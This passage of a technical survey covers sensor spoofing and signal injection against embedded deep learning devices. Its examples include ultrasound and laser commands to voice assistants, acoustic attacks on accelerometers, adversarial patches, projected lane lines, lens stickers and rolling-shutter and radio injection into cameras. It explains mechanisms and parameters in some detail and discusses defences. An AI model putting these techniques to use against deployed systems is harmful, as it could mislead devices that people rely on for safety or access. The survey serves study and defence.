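# Input trust and sensor spoofing in closed embedded deep learning systems

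## What is a closed deep learning device, and why was its input trusted?

A closed deep learning system is an application that runs a neural network on data from a closely coupled sensor and takes no input from files or from a network open to users. The sensor counts as coupled whether it shares a housing with the processor or connects to it by cable. Examples are cameras in cars, face-recognition terminals at office doors and small detectors that switch on the lights when somebody enters a room, as long as nobody adds a way to load pictures from outside.

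An open service, such as a website that labels photographs, accepts files from anybody, so its operator has to treat every upload as possibly hostile. A closed system gets its pictures from its own camera instead of from uploads, and its software commonly accepts them without checking. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey of attacks on sensors, traces the problem to the hardware. A transducer, the part that turns light, sound or pressure into an electrical signal, converts real and faked stimuli in the same way, and the controller acts on whatever signal it receives.

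This report uses two devices as running examples. The first is a person detector that classifies images on the device, so no image has to leave it. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical use, in which a small camera and a model detect whether anyone is in the room, and the result wakes a screen or adjusts the lighting and heating. The second is a door camera with no model of its own. It sends each picture over the internet to the manufacturer's servers (the backend), where a model checks whether the face belongs to a resident and returns the result.

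### Models, attackers and trust boundaries

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions that turns one set of numbers into another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes training from deployment, when the finished model processes new, unlabelled data. Running the model on one such input is called inference. In the person detector, inference turns the pixel values of a single frame into a score for "person present", which ordinary software then compares with a threshold.

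An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a human to notice, to change the model's answer. NIST calls this attack evasion. The software still runs exactly as written. Malformed input, by contrast, breaks the rules of its data format and triggers a bug in the program that reads it, regardless of how the model would have responded to the content.

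Every data path has a trust boundary, a point beyond which data pass without further checks. In the person detector it is usually at the camera connection, because the driver passes on whatever pixels it receives. The door camera has a second one at the backend. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides robots and vehicles into four layers, from sensors up to cloud services, partly to separate domains of trust. In this scheme, drivers and low-level wiring connect the hardware to the system software, and network interfaces connect the decision-making software to the cloud. These connections are natural places to look for a missing check.

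Whether a missing check matters depends on who can take advantage of it. An attacker model is a description of what an attacker can touch, know and do. Most of what follows involves four kinds of attacker. A remote attacker has only a network connection. A nearby attacker can place objects, light, sound or radio waves around the device but cannot open it. Someone with physical access can open the case and change the wiring for a while. The owner can do all of that with unlimited time and an administrator's password, and may buy a second unit to take apart. The owner can be an attacker, even though the device is supposed to serve them, because the person with the best access is sometimes the person the device is meant to check. One example is an employee who controls the phone that runs a face check.

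Standard scoring schemes classify an attacker's position differently. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws, allows four values for the route of an attack: network, adjacent, local and physical. None of them singles out the owner, and a person with a projector across the street from a camera fits none of them well. Whatever their position, attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, a black-box attacker knows nothing particular about it, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between.

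### The path of one image

When someone walks into the room with the person detector, light bounces off their clothes, passes through a fixed or adjustable-focus lens, and lands on the pixel array. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. Each pixel is a photodiode that builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. Photodiodes do not distinguish colours, so a mosaic of filters covers them, most often in the Bayer pattern, which has one red, one blue and two green filters in every square of four. Many sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows one after another, so the bottom of a frame is captured slightly later than the top. Analog-to-digital converters then turn each charge into a number.

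Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a review of car camera security, that many image sensors edit the picture on the chip, for instance by repairing defective pixels or cropping. The sensor then sends the pixel values to the processor as a raw stream, typically over CSI-2, the standard interface for embedded cameras.

At the processor, the image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw stream into a colour picture. It first subtracts a dark baseline, which it takes from pixels that the manufacturer has shielded from light. *ISPCloak* (2026), a paper on deceiving detectors of AI-generated images, lists white balance, demosaicing, colour conversion and gamma correction among the steps that follow. Demosaicing fills in the missing colours. Each pixel measures only one of three colours, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Many ISPs also reduce the number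 of bits per pixel, shrink the image and compress it. The model therefore receives a heavily processed reconstruction of the scene even when there is no attacker.

The model reads the finished frame from memory. In the person detector, the model then outputs a yes or a no. The door camera sends the frame in a message across the home network and the internet to the backend, which unpacks it for its own model. Data also flow back to the camera. Kühr and colleagues describe a loop in which software uses the current picture to set the exposure of later ones, so a burst of light in one frame can affect the next.

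The table shows who could alter the image at each stage.

| Stage | Who could alter the image | How |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Anyone nearby | Prints, stickers, screens, projectors, or lasers aimed at objects in view |
| Lens | Someone nearby | Sound that disturbs a movable lens; light that causes flare |
| Pixel array and converters | Someone nearby | Infrared light; light that flickers in time with the row-by-row exposure |
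| Link to the processor | Someone nearby | Radio waves that the wiring picks up, as Zhang and colleagues describe |
| Link to the processor | Someone with physical access, or the owner | Another source of pixels in place of the camera |
| ISP | A nearby attacker who knows its processing steps | Patterns that appear only after the ISP has shrunk the picture |
| ISP | A supplier, or someone who tampers with the supplier's data | A hidden trigger in an ISP that itself uses machine learning |
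| Memory and model | The owner, or a remote attacker who has broken into the software | A changed frame, changed weights or simply a changed answer |
| Network (door camera) | The owner, or a remote attacker on the link | Another image in place of the one in transit |
| Server (door camera) | A remote attacker | Messages that imitate a real camera; a break-in at the backend |

The supplier fits none of the four positions, because it acts before the device reaches its buyer. *ISPCloak* cites a published demonstration of this threat, the Neural Invisibility Cloak attack, in which poisoned training data caused a learned ISP to erase chosen objects from its output images.

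The row for memory deserves more attention than it usually gets for a person detector. Embedded software often ships as a single program containing the operating system, network code and application. Warden and colleagues explain that the rest of the code in such a program can reach raw sensor data in memory, and that the operating system usually does not or cannot restrict access. They are concerned with spying, but code that can read a frame in shared memory can often overwrite it too. A remote attacker may therefore be able to reach the image through the Wi-Fi connection a detector uses for settings and updates, even if the detector classifies everything locally. Warden and colleagues propose putting the model inside the sensor so that only the model's output leaves it.

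In most published attacks, the attacker never sends the device a file. Of the 38 attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated by risk, 32 begin in the physical world, five in the application software and one on the connection between sensor and processor. Some of the physical attacks work only within 10 centimetres of the camera, while those with the longest range fall in a band that extends to 100 metres. The software attacks tend to need an earlier break-in before the attacker can access the image. These counts reflect what researchers study more than what attackers do, and they concern cars that process images on board, so they offer little evidence about the door camera's backend.

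### The closed-environment argument of 2017

The idea that a closed system has safer input predates most of this work and appears in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017). The paper reports dozens of ordinary programming errors in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three software packages for building neural networks, and examines how an attacker might exploit them. Its example is a program that recognises handwritten digits.

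Xiao and colleagues named three attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker can supply something the program will process. An attacker can construct a malformed input image, pollute or mislabel training data that comes from outside, or offer a doctored model to a developer who would rather download one than build it. NIST's later taxonomy has close counterparts in control over test data, training data and the model. However, it leaves conventional software bugs, the main subject of Xiao and colleagues' work, to other classifications.

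Their remark about cameras applies only to the input image. The digit recogniser reads images from files, so an attacker can prepare a malicious one. They wrote that the attack surface is "significantly reduced" for a program fed by a directly connected camera. They did not say the same of training data or models, and they were right not to, because a built-in camera does not make a person detector with a poisoned model any safer.

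In their discussion section on closed environments, they say the risk of malformed input is arguably lower when a camera's software takes data only from the built-in sensor than when users control the files or the network. They say some risk remains because the sensor's integrity can be compromised and because, if the sensor talks to a cloud server where the model runs, attackers could work out the communication protocol and attack the backend directly.

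The first reason applies to both running examples, but the second applies only to the door camera. An attacker who can imitate the camera's messages can send the backend any bytes without using the camera, including malformed files the camera would never produce, so the system is no longer closed at the backend.

The argument is one short paragraph, with no experiment, device or measurement of how much the risk falls. The attacks that Xiao and colleagues demonstrated assume input from files or networks. Their conclusion that closed applications are less risky but "not completely immune" is suitably modest. The first reason is also vaguer than it looks, because a compromised sensor could mean one that somebody has replaced, one with altered internal software, or an intact one that responds to a misleading stimulus. Only the first two give an attacker much chance of producing malformed data.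 The intact sensor still delivers correctly formatted frames, but with the wrong content. Xiao and colleagues were writing about software bugs, so they had little reason to separate that case from the others.

### Well-formed, authentic and true input

Within its scope, the argument is largely right. An image file contains its own width, height and colour table, and the program that opens it has to use these values before it has confirmed that they make sense. Several of the flaws that Xiao and colleagues found were in code that handles such files. A raw frame from a built-in camera contains no such values, because the manufacturer fixed its size and layout in advance. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels at one byte per pixel is always 307,200 bytes long, and every possible combination of those bytes is a valid picture.

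The model itself adds little risk here. Xiao and colleagues observed that almost all images take the same path through a digit classifier's code, because each one goes through the same layers of calculation. Warden and colleagues likewise report that machine-learning workloads contain very few branches that depend on the data. An attacker who changes the pixels can therefore change the results of the arithmetic but has hardly any influence over which instructions run.

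A camera connection leaves a little room for malformed data, because a USB camera tells the computer which video formats it offers. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53104* documents a flaw in the Linux driver for such cameras. When a device announced frames of an undefined format, the driver reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. An attacker could trigger this with a purpose-built fake camera, but not by holding a photograph up to a real one. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-53104* (2025) lists the flaw as exploited in practice, with an entry dated 5 February 2025, and describes it as a way to gain higher privileges through physical access.

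In the other case, the malformed data came through the camera. Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal* reports that researchers showed a face-recognition terminal a QR code containing a database command, and the terminal accepted them as a valid user. The image itself was valid, but a second program decoded the text in it and passed that text on without checking it. A fixed input format therefore protects a device only until a later program extracts a new kind of data from the image.

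The word "trusted" is used too broadly in these discussions, so this reference uses its own, non-standard distinction between three properties of an input. An input is well-formed if it parses correctly, authentic if it came from this sensor at this time, and true if it matches the scene.

Close coupling helps a good deal with the first property. A damaged image file that would crash an open service cannot reach the person detector, because the detector's camera cannot produce such a file.

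The short cable does less to ensure authenticity. The standard version of CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates pixel data, and *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes how a device will accept substituted video on that link as its own camera's. Because the cable is short, an attacker needs physical access to the hardware, which rules out anyone who has only an internet connection but not the device's owner. Authenticity also depends on when the video was recorded. Yesterday's recording from the same camera is well-formed and was authentic when recorded, but it is a forgery if presented as a picture of the room today.

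Coupling the sensor to the processor does nothing to ensure that the input matches the scene. Suppose someone shines a rapidly flickering light at the person detector, and the rolling shutter turns it into dark and bright stripes across the frame. The file format is correct and the pixels came from the right sensor a moment ago, but there are no stripes in the room. Neither a shorter cable nor a cryptographic signature on the frame would prevent this.

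A photograph of a person is a harder case, because the camera records the paper and ink accurately. The device's task has to determine what counts as the scene. The person detector has to report whether somebody is in the room, so for that task the photograph is false input. A traffic sign with a small adversarial sticker falls outside the scheme, because the picture shows both the sign and the sticker correctly and the error arises in the model. False input does not always require an attacker. Feng and colleagues note that in lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, an attacker's pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure of perception.

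## How can sound, light or radio waves falsify a sensor reading?

A working sensor can give a false reading because its parts respond to more than the quantity it is meant to measure. A microphone can turn ultrasound or laser light into a speech signal. An accelerometer, the chip that tracks motion in phones and fitness bands, can report movement while it lies still near a loudspeaker. These false data are correctly formatted and come from the real sensor. Signal injection means adding energy that a sensor or its wiring turns into false data. The physics is clearest in microphones and motion sensors, but it also applies to cameras.

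### The parts of a sensor and the signals they should ignore

A sensor's transducer produces a weak electrical signal, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter removes unwanted frequencies. An analog-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals, and a communication interface carries the numbers to the processor. A power supply runs the other parts.

In *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how each part can go wrong. (This is not the group that made the closed-environment argument in 2017.) Every sensor is designed to map a physical quantity to a number, as a microphone maps audible sound to a recording. Imperfect materials and circuits also create unintended mappings, and an out-of-band vulnerability is the security risk that results.

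An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor is designed to measure, but it is too strong or at the wrong frequency, like ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field signal is a different physical kind, like light reaching a microphone. Lidar spoofing fits neither category, because the attacker sends the kind of laser pulses a lidar is designed to receive. The terminology is not settled. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019), the first survey of the subject, borrowed "out-of-band" from communications, where it refers to a separate channel.

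Xiao, Zhu and colleagues look for attacks that nobody has tried yet by sorting energy into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. They use a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell represents the conversion of one kind into another. An attack is possible if a chain of these conversions can turn energy that the attacker sends into electricity. For laser light on a microphone, one chain runs from light to heat to movement to electricity.

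The grid shows which paths exist, but not how much energy reaches the target. For example, heat disturbs amplifiers, but no direct attack has used it because it is hard to send over a distance or to change quickly. Radio waves rarely affect the moving parts of MEMS chips, the tiny mechanical devices on silicon that serve as microphones and accelerometers in most phones. These parts are a few micrometres across, and affecting them would take wavelengths about as short, in the terahertz or near-infrared range.

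### Ultrasound that becomes speech

People cannot hear sound above about 20 kHz, and the filter in a microphone circuit should remove it. An attacker can get around the filter because the output of a real microphone or amplifier is not strictly proportional to its input. It also contains a small part proportional to the input squared:

output = A·s + B·s²

Take a 30 kHz tone, the carrier, and make its loudness rise and fall 1,000 times a second. The sound in the air is then

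s(t) = [1 + cos(2π·1,000·t)] · cos(2π·30,000·t)

This is the same as three steady tones at 29, 30 and 31 kHz, none of them audible. The squared term changes that. Since cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x, squaring the carrier produces a constant and a tone at 60 kHz, and the slow rise and fall in loudness multiplies both. The part of the output below 20 kHz is

B · [¾ + cos(2π·1,000·t) + ¼·cos(2π·2,000·t)]

The middle term is an audible 1 kHz tone that was not present in the air. The constant makes no sound, and the last term is a weaker overtone. The filter removes everything else, which lies at 29 to 31 kHz or 58 to 62 kHz. If recorded speech, rather than a single tone, controls the loudness, the microphone outputs the speech.

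The squared term also explains why these attacks need loud sources. If the ultrasound arrives at half the pressure, the false tone drops to a quarter of its strength.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used this effect to send commands to voice assistants. They tested 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, with an ultrasonic speaker that produced 125 decibels at 10 centimetres. A command counted only if the assistant transcribed every word correctly. Nearly all combinations of device and system worked, at distances from 2 centimetres for an iPhone 6 Plus to 175 centimetres for an iPhone 4s. An Amazon Echo responded at 165 centimetres.

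The iPhone 6 Plus could be woken but did not accept a full command. Because phones with the same assistant gave such different results, Zhang and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the audio hardware. The carrier frequency also matters. On a Nexus 7 tablet, carriers below 23 kHz produced overtones louder than the intended tone, and recognition failed.

Background noise also limited the attack. The command "turn on airplane mode" worked on an Apple Watch every time in office noise, but in only 30% of attempts in street noise. A portable version built around a smartphone, with less than $3 of added parts, worked from up to 27 centimetres away. The voice check on the wake words stopped only some attempts. Of 89 synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", 35 woke an iPhone 4s trained on a different voice.

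The attack range increased quickly. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a parallel study, reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Echo at 2 metres. At higher power, the attacker's loudspeaker starts to emit the hidden command audibly, because it also has a squared term. Roy and colleagues split the signal across 61 speakers in 2018 and reached 7.6 metres. The longest range that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues found in the literature is about 20 metres.

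### Vibration that becomes motion

A MEMS accelerometer contains a small mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip converts this displacement into a voltage. Sound also pushes on the mass, usually too weakly to affect the reading, but at the springs' resonant frequency each push adds to the last and the mass swings widely. In 2015 Son and colleagues used sound at resonance to disrupt drones' gyroscopes, which measure rotation.

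Resonance alone gives attackers only an oscillation of thousands of cycles a second, which looks nothing like the motion of walking or steering. Two defects later in the signal chain can make it more useful to them.

One way is aliasing, which occurs because the converter samples at regular intervals. Suppose a motion sensor takes 200 readings a second while its mass vibrates at 20,010 Hz. In the 5 milliseconds between readings, the mass completes 100.05 cycles. The 100 full cycles don't affect the reading, so each reading falls a twentieth of a cycle further along than the one before. The pattern repeats after 20 readings, or a tenth of a second, so the processor receives a smooth 10 Hz oscillation, as if somebody were shaking the device by hand. In general, the false frequency is |f − k·fₛ|, where f is the real frequency, fₛ is the sampling rate and k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ.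 Here, that is |20,010 − 100·200| = 10 Hz.

At exactly 20,000 Hz, the false frequency is zero because every reading samples the mass at the same point in its swing, so the sensor outputs a constant acceleration. A good filter ahead of the converter would prevent these false readings by removing the vibration from the signal.

The other defect is saturation. An amplifier has a highest and a lowest output, and it flattens any wave that goes beyond them. Suppose the vibration swings between −2 g and +2 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but the amplifier cannot go below −1 g. The original wave averages zero, but cutting off the bottom of each cycle raises the average to about +0.22 g. The filter then removes the fast oscillation and leaves the average, so the sensor reports a steady 0.22 g. Clipping the top and bottom equally would leave the average at zero, while cutting off the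 entire lower half (rectification) would raise it to about 0.64 g. A better filter does not help, because the false signal is now constant and looks just like real acceleration.

*WALNUT*, a paper presented by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues in April 2017, showed how common both defects were. They placed two units of each of 20 accelerometer models, from five manufacturers, 10 centimetres below a loudspeaker in an isolation chamber. They played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at around 110 decibels and looked for readings that deviated by at least 0.1 g. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings, the sign of a leaky filter, and 13 gave constant false readings, the sign of clipping. Both units of each model behaved identically, so an attacker can find the right frequency by testing another unit of the same model. Three of the five models from Murata, all meant for cars, showed no effect. Most of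 the unaffected chips were larger than the others.

The team then varied the tone to draw the letters of "WALNUT" in the sensors' output. They could keep control indefinitely with clipping, but only for one or two seconds with aliasing on digital accelerometers, whose converters sample at slightly irregular intervals. Aliasing worked for up to 30 seconds on some sensors read by converters with steadier timing.

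Two demonstrations attacked whole devices rather than bare chips. A $5 speaker made a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour, and a music file played on a phone's own speaker took over an app that lets the user steer a toy car by tilting the phone. The second attack does not require the attacker to be near the phone. Trippel and colleagues suggest that an email or web page could deliver the music.

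### Light and radio waves

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) sent commands to voice assistants by varying a laser's brightness to match the waveform of speech, bypassing the walls and locked doors that normally keep strangers out of earshot. They tested 17 products and required four commands to succeed three times in a row. At 30 centimetres, the power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home speaker to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung phone. At 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, the Google Home and one Echo model still responded at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor.

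One of the products, the Google Nest Cam IQ, a home security camera with a voice assistant, accepted commands sent by a 60-milliwatt laser across a 50-metre corridor. In a more realistic test, Sugawara and colleagues used a laser from a bell tower to send commands to a Google Home speaker 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

The attacker must know where the microphone opening is, have a line of sight to it and aim carefully. The team used a telephoto lens, a geared tripod and a telescope. The range can end abruptly. On a Google Home Mini, 39 of 40 commands worked at 20 metres, 27 worked at 25 metres and none worked at 27 metres.

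To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and shone a focused beam on its parts. Light on the amplifier chip produced a current that the circuit processed as sound, and less than 0.1 milliwatts saturated it. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy eliminated that response. Light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that vibrates with sound, still produced a signal, probably because it made the membrane move.

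Radio waves enter a device mainly through its wiring. Any conductor can act as an antenna, and it picks up the most energy when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. At 1 GHz that is 7.5 centimetres, a plausible length for a cable inside a small device. In 2015, Kasmi and Lopes Esteves used headphone cables as antennas to send voice commands to smartphones. An amplifier can also turn a radio wave of constant strength into a steady offset, through the rectification described above. Tu and colleagues used this effect to falsify temperature readings in 2019. Interference can also travel along a power cable, and attacks have used a phone's charging cable to create false touches on its screen.

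### How practical are these attacks?

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues scored published attacks by the knowledge they require, the distance they cover, and the cost and size of the equipment. The table summarises their results and adds distances and aiming requirements for lasers from Sugawara and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Longest distance shown | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
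| Ultrasound on microphones | Nothing about the particular sensor | About 20 m | Mostly under $1,000 |
| Sound on motion sensors | The resonant frequency | 7.7 m | Usually an audio amplifier that is awkward to carry |
| Laser on microphones | Where the microphone opening is | 110 m | About $1,000 to $5,000, plus a tripod at long range |
| Radio waves | Which frequency the wiring picks up | Over 10 m, but often 10 cm or less | Often over $10,000 and bulky |
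| Interference through power cables | Which frequency the circuit picks up | Over 10 m of cable | From a few hundred dollars to over $10,000 |

Their review lists a range of 25 metres for *Light Commands*, but the original paper reports 110 metres. The difference doesn't affect the score, because any range over 10 metres falls into the top category.

There is good reason to discount many of the headline results, because researchers often choose conditions that favour the attack, such as a quiet room and a loudspeaker a few centimetres from an exposed chip. Walker and Saxena argued in 2021 that attacks that recover speech from a phone's motion sensors are less threatening in realistic settings than the original papers suggested.

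A false reading may also fail to change what the device does. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues studied this problem in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024). Xiao, Zhu and colleagues cite that paper for the view that such attacks pose minimal threat to specific applications, partly because of fail-safe logic. A drone's controller can predict roughly what its sensors should report after each motor command, so a large mismatch can trigger an emergency mode. Flight controllers also ignore most oscillations faster than about 5 Hz.

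An attacker can adapt to these protections. A controller that ignores a 10 Hz oscillation may still respond to a constant offset, which aliasing or clipping can produce. An offset of one degree per second in a gyroscope adds up to 60 degrees of false rotation in a minute. Feedback can make the effects worse, because a camera stabiliser that acts on a false reading will shake the picture. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues also expect the equipment to get smaller, since a phone can generate the single tones for which many laboratories still use a signal generator.

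These positions are compatible, because the 2026 scores rate how easily an attacker can falsify a reading, while the hardness argument concerns whether the whole machine then misbehaves. That argument is strongest for drones and cars, which have feedback, several sensors and a physical model to check against. It is weaker for a smart speaker or a small detector that acts on one sensor and has no independent way to check the reading. The tower experiment showed that attacks on smart speakers can work outside a laboratory, but not that anyone outside research has used them.

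### Defences inside the sensor

Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple and others about their findings before publishing, and eeNews Europe's *Easily tricked MEMS are security threat says university* reported that the *WALNUT* team had offered to help accelerometer makers with redesigns. The underlying weaknesses remain widespread. In 2026, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues still described nonlinearity as common in microphones and impossible to eliminate. They add that factory tests mostly check accuracy with the intended signal, and that datasheets leave out the unintended responses.

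What a filter can stop depends on its position in the signal chain. Once the squared term has turned ultrasound into speech, a later filter cannot separate it from a real voice. A better remedy is a microphone that barely responds to ultrasound, and Zhang and colleagues give the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. In an accelerometer, a sharper filter before the converter prevents aliasing, but preventing clipping requires an amplifier with a wider range.

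Shielding has a similar problem, since a microphone has to let sound in. Some manufacturers already cover the amplifier chip with opaque resin, but the diaphragm stays exposed to light. Sound-damping material around an accelerometer makes the package larger. One proposed defense against radio waves adds a dummy circuit that picks up the same interference but cannot sense the real quantity, so any signal on it reveals an attack.

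Devices already in use can only receive new software. Trippel and colleagues propose taking accelerometer readings at random moments, which breaks the fixed relation between vibration and sampling that aliasing depends on. Alternatively, the software can take pairs of readings half a vibration cycle apart and average them, so the false parts cancel. For a 5 kHz resonance, the gap would be 0.1 milliseconds. Neither method removes the offset from a clipped amplifier, because it is present at every instant. Of the 17 models that responded to sound in the researchers' tests, only four had the aliasing problem alone.

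For microphones, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the traces that ultrasound leaves between 500 and 1,000 Hz. It labelled all 14 test recordings correctly, but every one was a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on ordinary speech or against an attacker who knows about it.

All these defences assume that the manufacturer delivers the circuit it designed. *SenTrojan* (2026) investigates malicious changes hidden in a sensor's circuits that make a previously resistant sensor respond to a signal the attacker chooses.

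## How are cameras deceived from outside the device?

Without opening a camera, an attacker can deceive it by changing the scene in front of it, the light passing through its lens, or the electrical signals inside it. In each case, the device still receives frames from its own camera over its own cable. The methods differ in how close the attacker must be, which cameras they work on, and whether they leave traces that software could detect.

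### Printed patches and projected light

A printed patch is an adversarial example on paper. To design one, an attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly adjusts its colours to lower the model's score for the right answer. The attacker also varies the simulated distance, angle and lighting, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values will not work once it has been printed and photographed. Kühr and colleagues list stickers that cover a small part of an object, prints that cover all of it, and 3D-printed shapes that a classifier mislabels from many viewing angles.

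A patch's effect depends on what the device does with the model's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites two driving studies with contrasting results. Sato and colleagues showed in 2021 that patches on the road surface could make a lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane before the driver had time to react. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks which hid an object from a detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to change the behaviour of a complete car with tracking, planning and control software.

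An attacker can also use a projector instead of a print, and can switch it on and off. Nguyen and colleagues tested one on a small research vehicle that steers by a single camera. Its neural network examines the bottom half of each frame and predicts the point the vehicle should head for, which a simple controller converts into a steering command. In each 13-second run, the vehicle drove normally for five seconds, then a projector cast false lane lines on the track for the remaining eight.

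Over ten runs, the projector attack made steering deviate from its normal average by 0.274 on the vehicle's own scale, compared with 0.018 without an attack. A one-step adversarial example produced almost the same deviation (0.272), but the team inserted it into the vehicle's software just before the model, which an attacker could do only by breaking in. The projector attack also added no processing time, so a monitor that checks for slowdowns would miss it.

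The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.226 to 0.322, looks too narrow. Ten runs with the reported standard deviation of 0.125 should give roughly 0.185 to 0.363, which is still far above the baseline. A bigger limitation is that the team measured steering commands, not whether the vehicle left its lane. The vehicle also drove at walking pace, under controlled lighting and without defences. Outdoors, a projector would have to compete with daylight.

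Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking whether road markings stay consistent from frame to frame, but they did not test this. Kühr and colleagues found no research devoted solely to defences in the physical scene.

### Stickers and reflections at the lens

An attacker who can touch the camera can cause errors without altering any object in view. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Camera Stickers*, placed a mostly transparent sticker with small coloured dots over a lens. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a large, faint smudge. The researchers chose the dots so that the smudges made a classifier mistake one kind of object for another, and this worked about half the time. The sticker affects every picture the camera takes, but software could look for the smudges because they stay in the same place while the scene changes.

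Light can produce a similar effect from a distance. Some of the light entering a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a faint copy, called a ghost. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) pointed a projector at the camera and calculated a pattern whose ghost a classifier would mistake for an object they chose. The camera's automatic exposure darkened the real scene in response to the bright beam, which made the ghost stand out. Success rates reached 100% at some distances. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens, and the projector appears in the image as a bright spot.

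A cruder attack is to dazzle the camera with a strong light. High dynamic range imaging, which can combine pictures taken at different exposures, offers some protection because the short exposure keeps detail that the long one loses. Kühr and colleagues demonstrated this on their own test equipment.

### Stripes from light and blur from sound

A camera with a rolling shutter starts exposing its rows one after another, so a very short flash appears as a bright horizontal stripe. Suppose a sensor with 1,000 rows delivers 30 frames a second and spends the whole frame time reading out the rows. It starts a new row every 33 microseconds. If each row collects light for 1 millisecond, about 30 neighbouring rows are collecting at any moment, and the flash brightens only those rows. A flash 1 millisecond later would brighten the next 30 rows down.

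A light that flickers 600 times a second goes through 20 cycles per frame and leaves 20 stripes, 50 rows apart. The stripes stay in place from frame to frame because 600 is a multiple of the frame rate, 30 frames a second; at 610 flickers a second they would drift. A longer exposure makes the stripes fainter, and at 1.67 milliseconds they disappear, because each row then collects exactly one full cycle of light and dark. A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once, would record a uniformly brighter or darker frame.

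In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues demonstrated this attack on seven cameras with an inexpensive laser. With well-chosen settings, the attack hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors would otherwise have found. The stripes can confuse a detector without completely covering an object, because they add false edges and brightness changes.

Sound can interfere with cameras that have image stabilisation, which use a motion sensor to detect shaking and shift the lens or image sensor to cancel it. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to falsify the motion sensor's readings, and the stabiliser blurred the picture by compensating for movement that had not happened. Depending on the blur, detectors missed objects, mislabelled them or reported objects that were not there. A cheap camera with a fixed lens, like the one in the person detector,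 usually has no stabiliser to attack.

### Radio interference in CCD cameras

Radio waves can affect a camera even when their source has no view of the lens, but the result depends on how the sensor measures charge. A CCD (charge-coupled device) moves the charge from each pixel in turn to a single measuring circuit. A CMOS sensor, the type in most consumer cameras, has a measuring circuit in every pixel.

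In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic expected CCD sensors to be easier targets than CMOS sensors because interference has more opportunity to enter before amplification. After successful attacks on CCD cameras, they repeated their frequency sweep on two CMOS cameras. The pictures hardly changed, apart from a few dips in quality on a Logitech C922. They concluded that these two cameras were not susceptible to the attack, but did not rule out that other forms of interference might affect them.

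The early CCD attack could add only grey patterns, which were noticeable only in the dark. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) injected colour pictures in normal light by exploiting aliasing, as in the attacks on accelerometers. A CCD camera's converter measures the pixels one after another at a fixed rate, so a radio frequency that is an exact multiple of that rate gives every pixel the same offset. The attacker can make this offset positive or negative, and can draw a picture by varying the signal's strength during readout.

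Producing colour requires a frequency halfway between two multiples. The offset then changes sign from one pixel to the next, so in a row of alternating red and green pixels, one colour increases while the other decreases.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original metal cases, and it worked on all of them. From 7 centimetres away, the team added flames to pictures without fire and covered real fires with stripes. The accuracy of two fire detectors on two sets of images fell from 77–83% to 15–21%. The team also injected QR codes, which more than ten scanning systems read correctly. A radio signal can therefore deliver text to a program that decodes QR codes, such as the one researchers exploited in the face-recognition terminal.

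Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras, so their result matters mainly for microscopes, industrial cameras and some surveillance systems, where CCDs remain common.

### How a lost row changes the colours

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) found a different weakness in CMOS cameras. Owners of phones, webcams and hobby cameras had complained for years about purple stripes in their pictures. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the stripes on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They moved a magnetic probe between the sensor, the cable and the processor board, and found that only interference with the cable caused the stripes.

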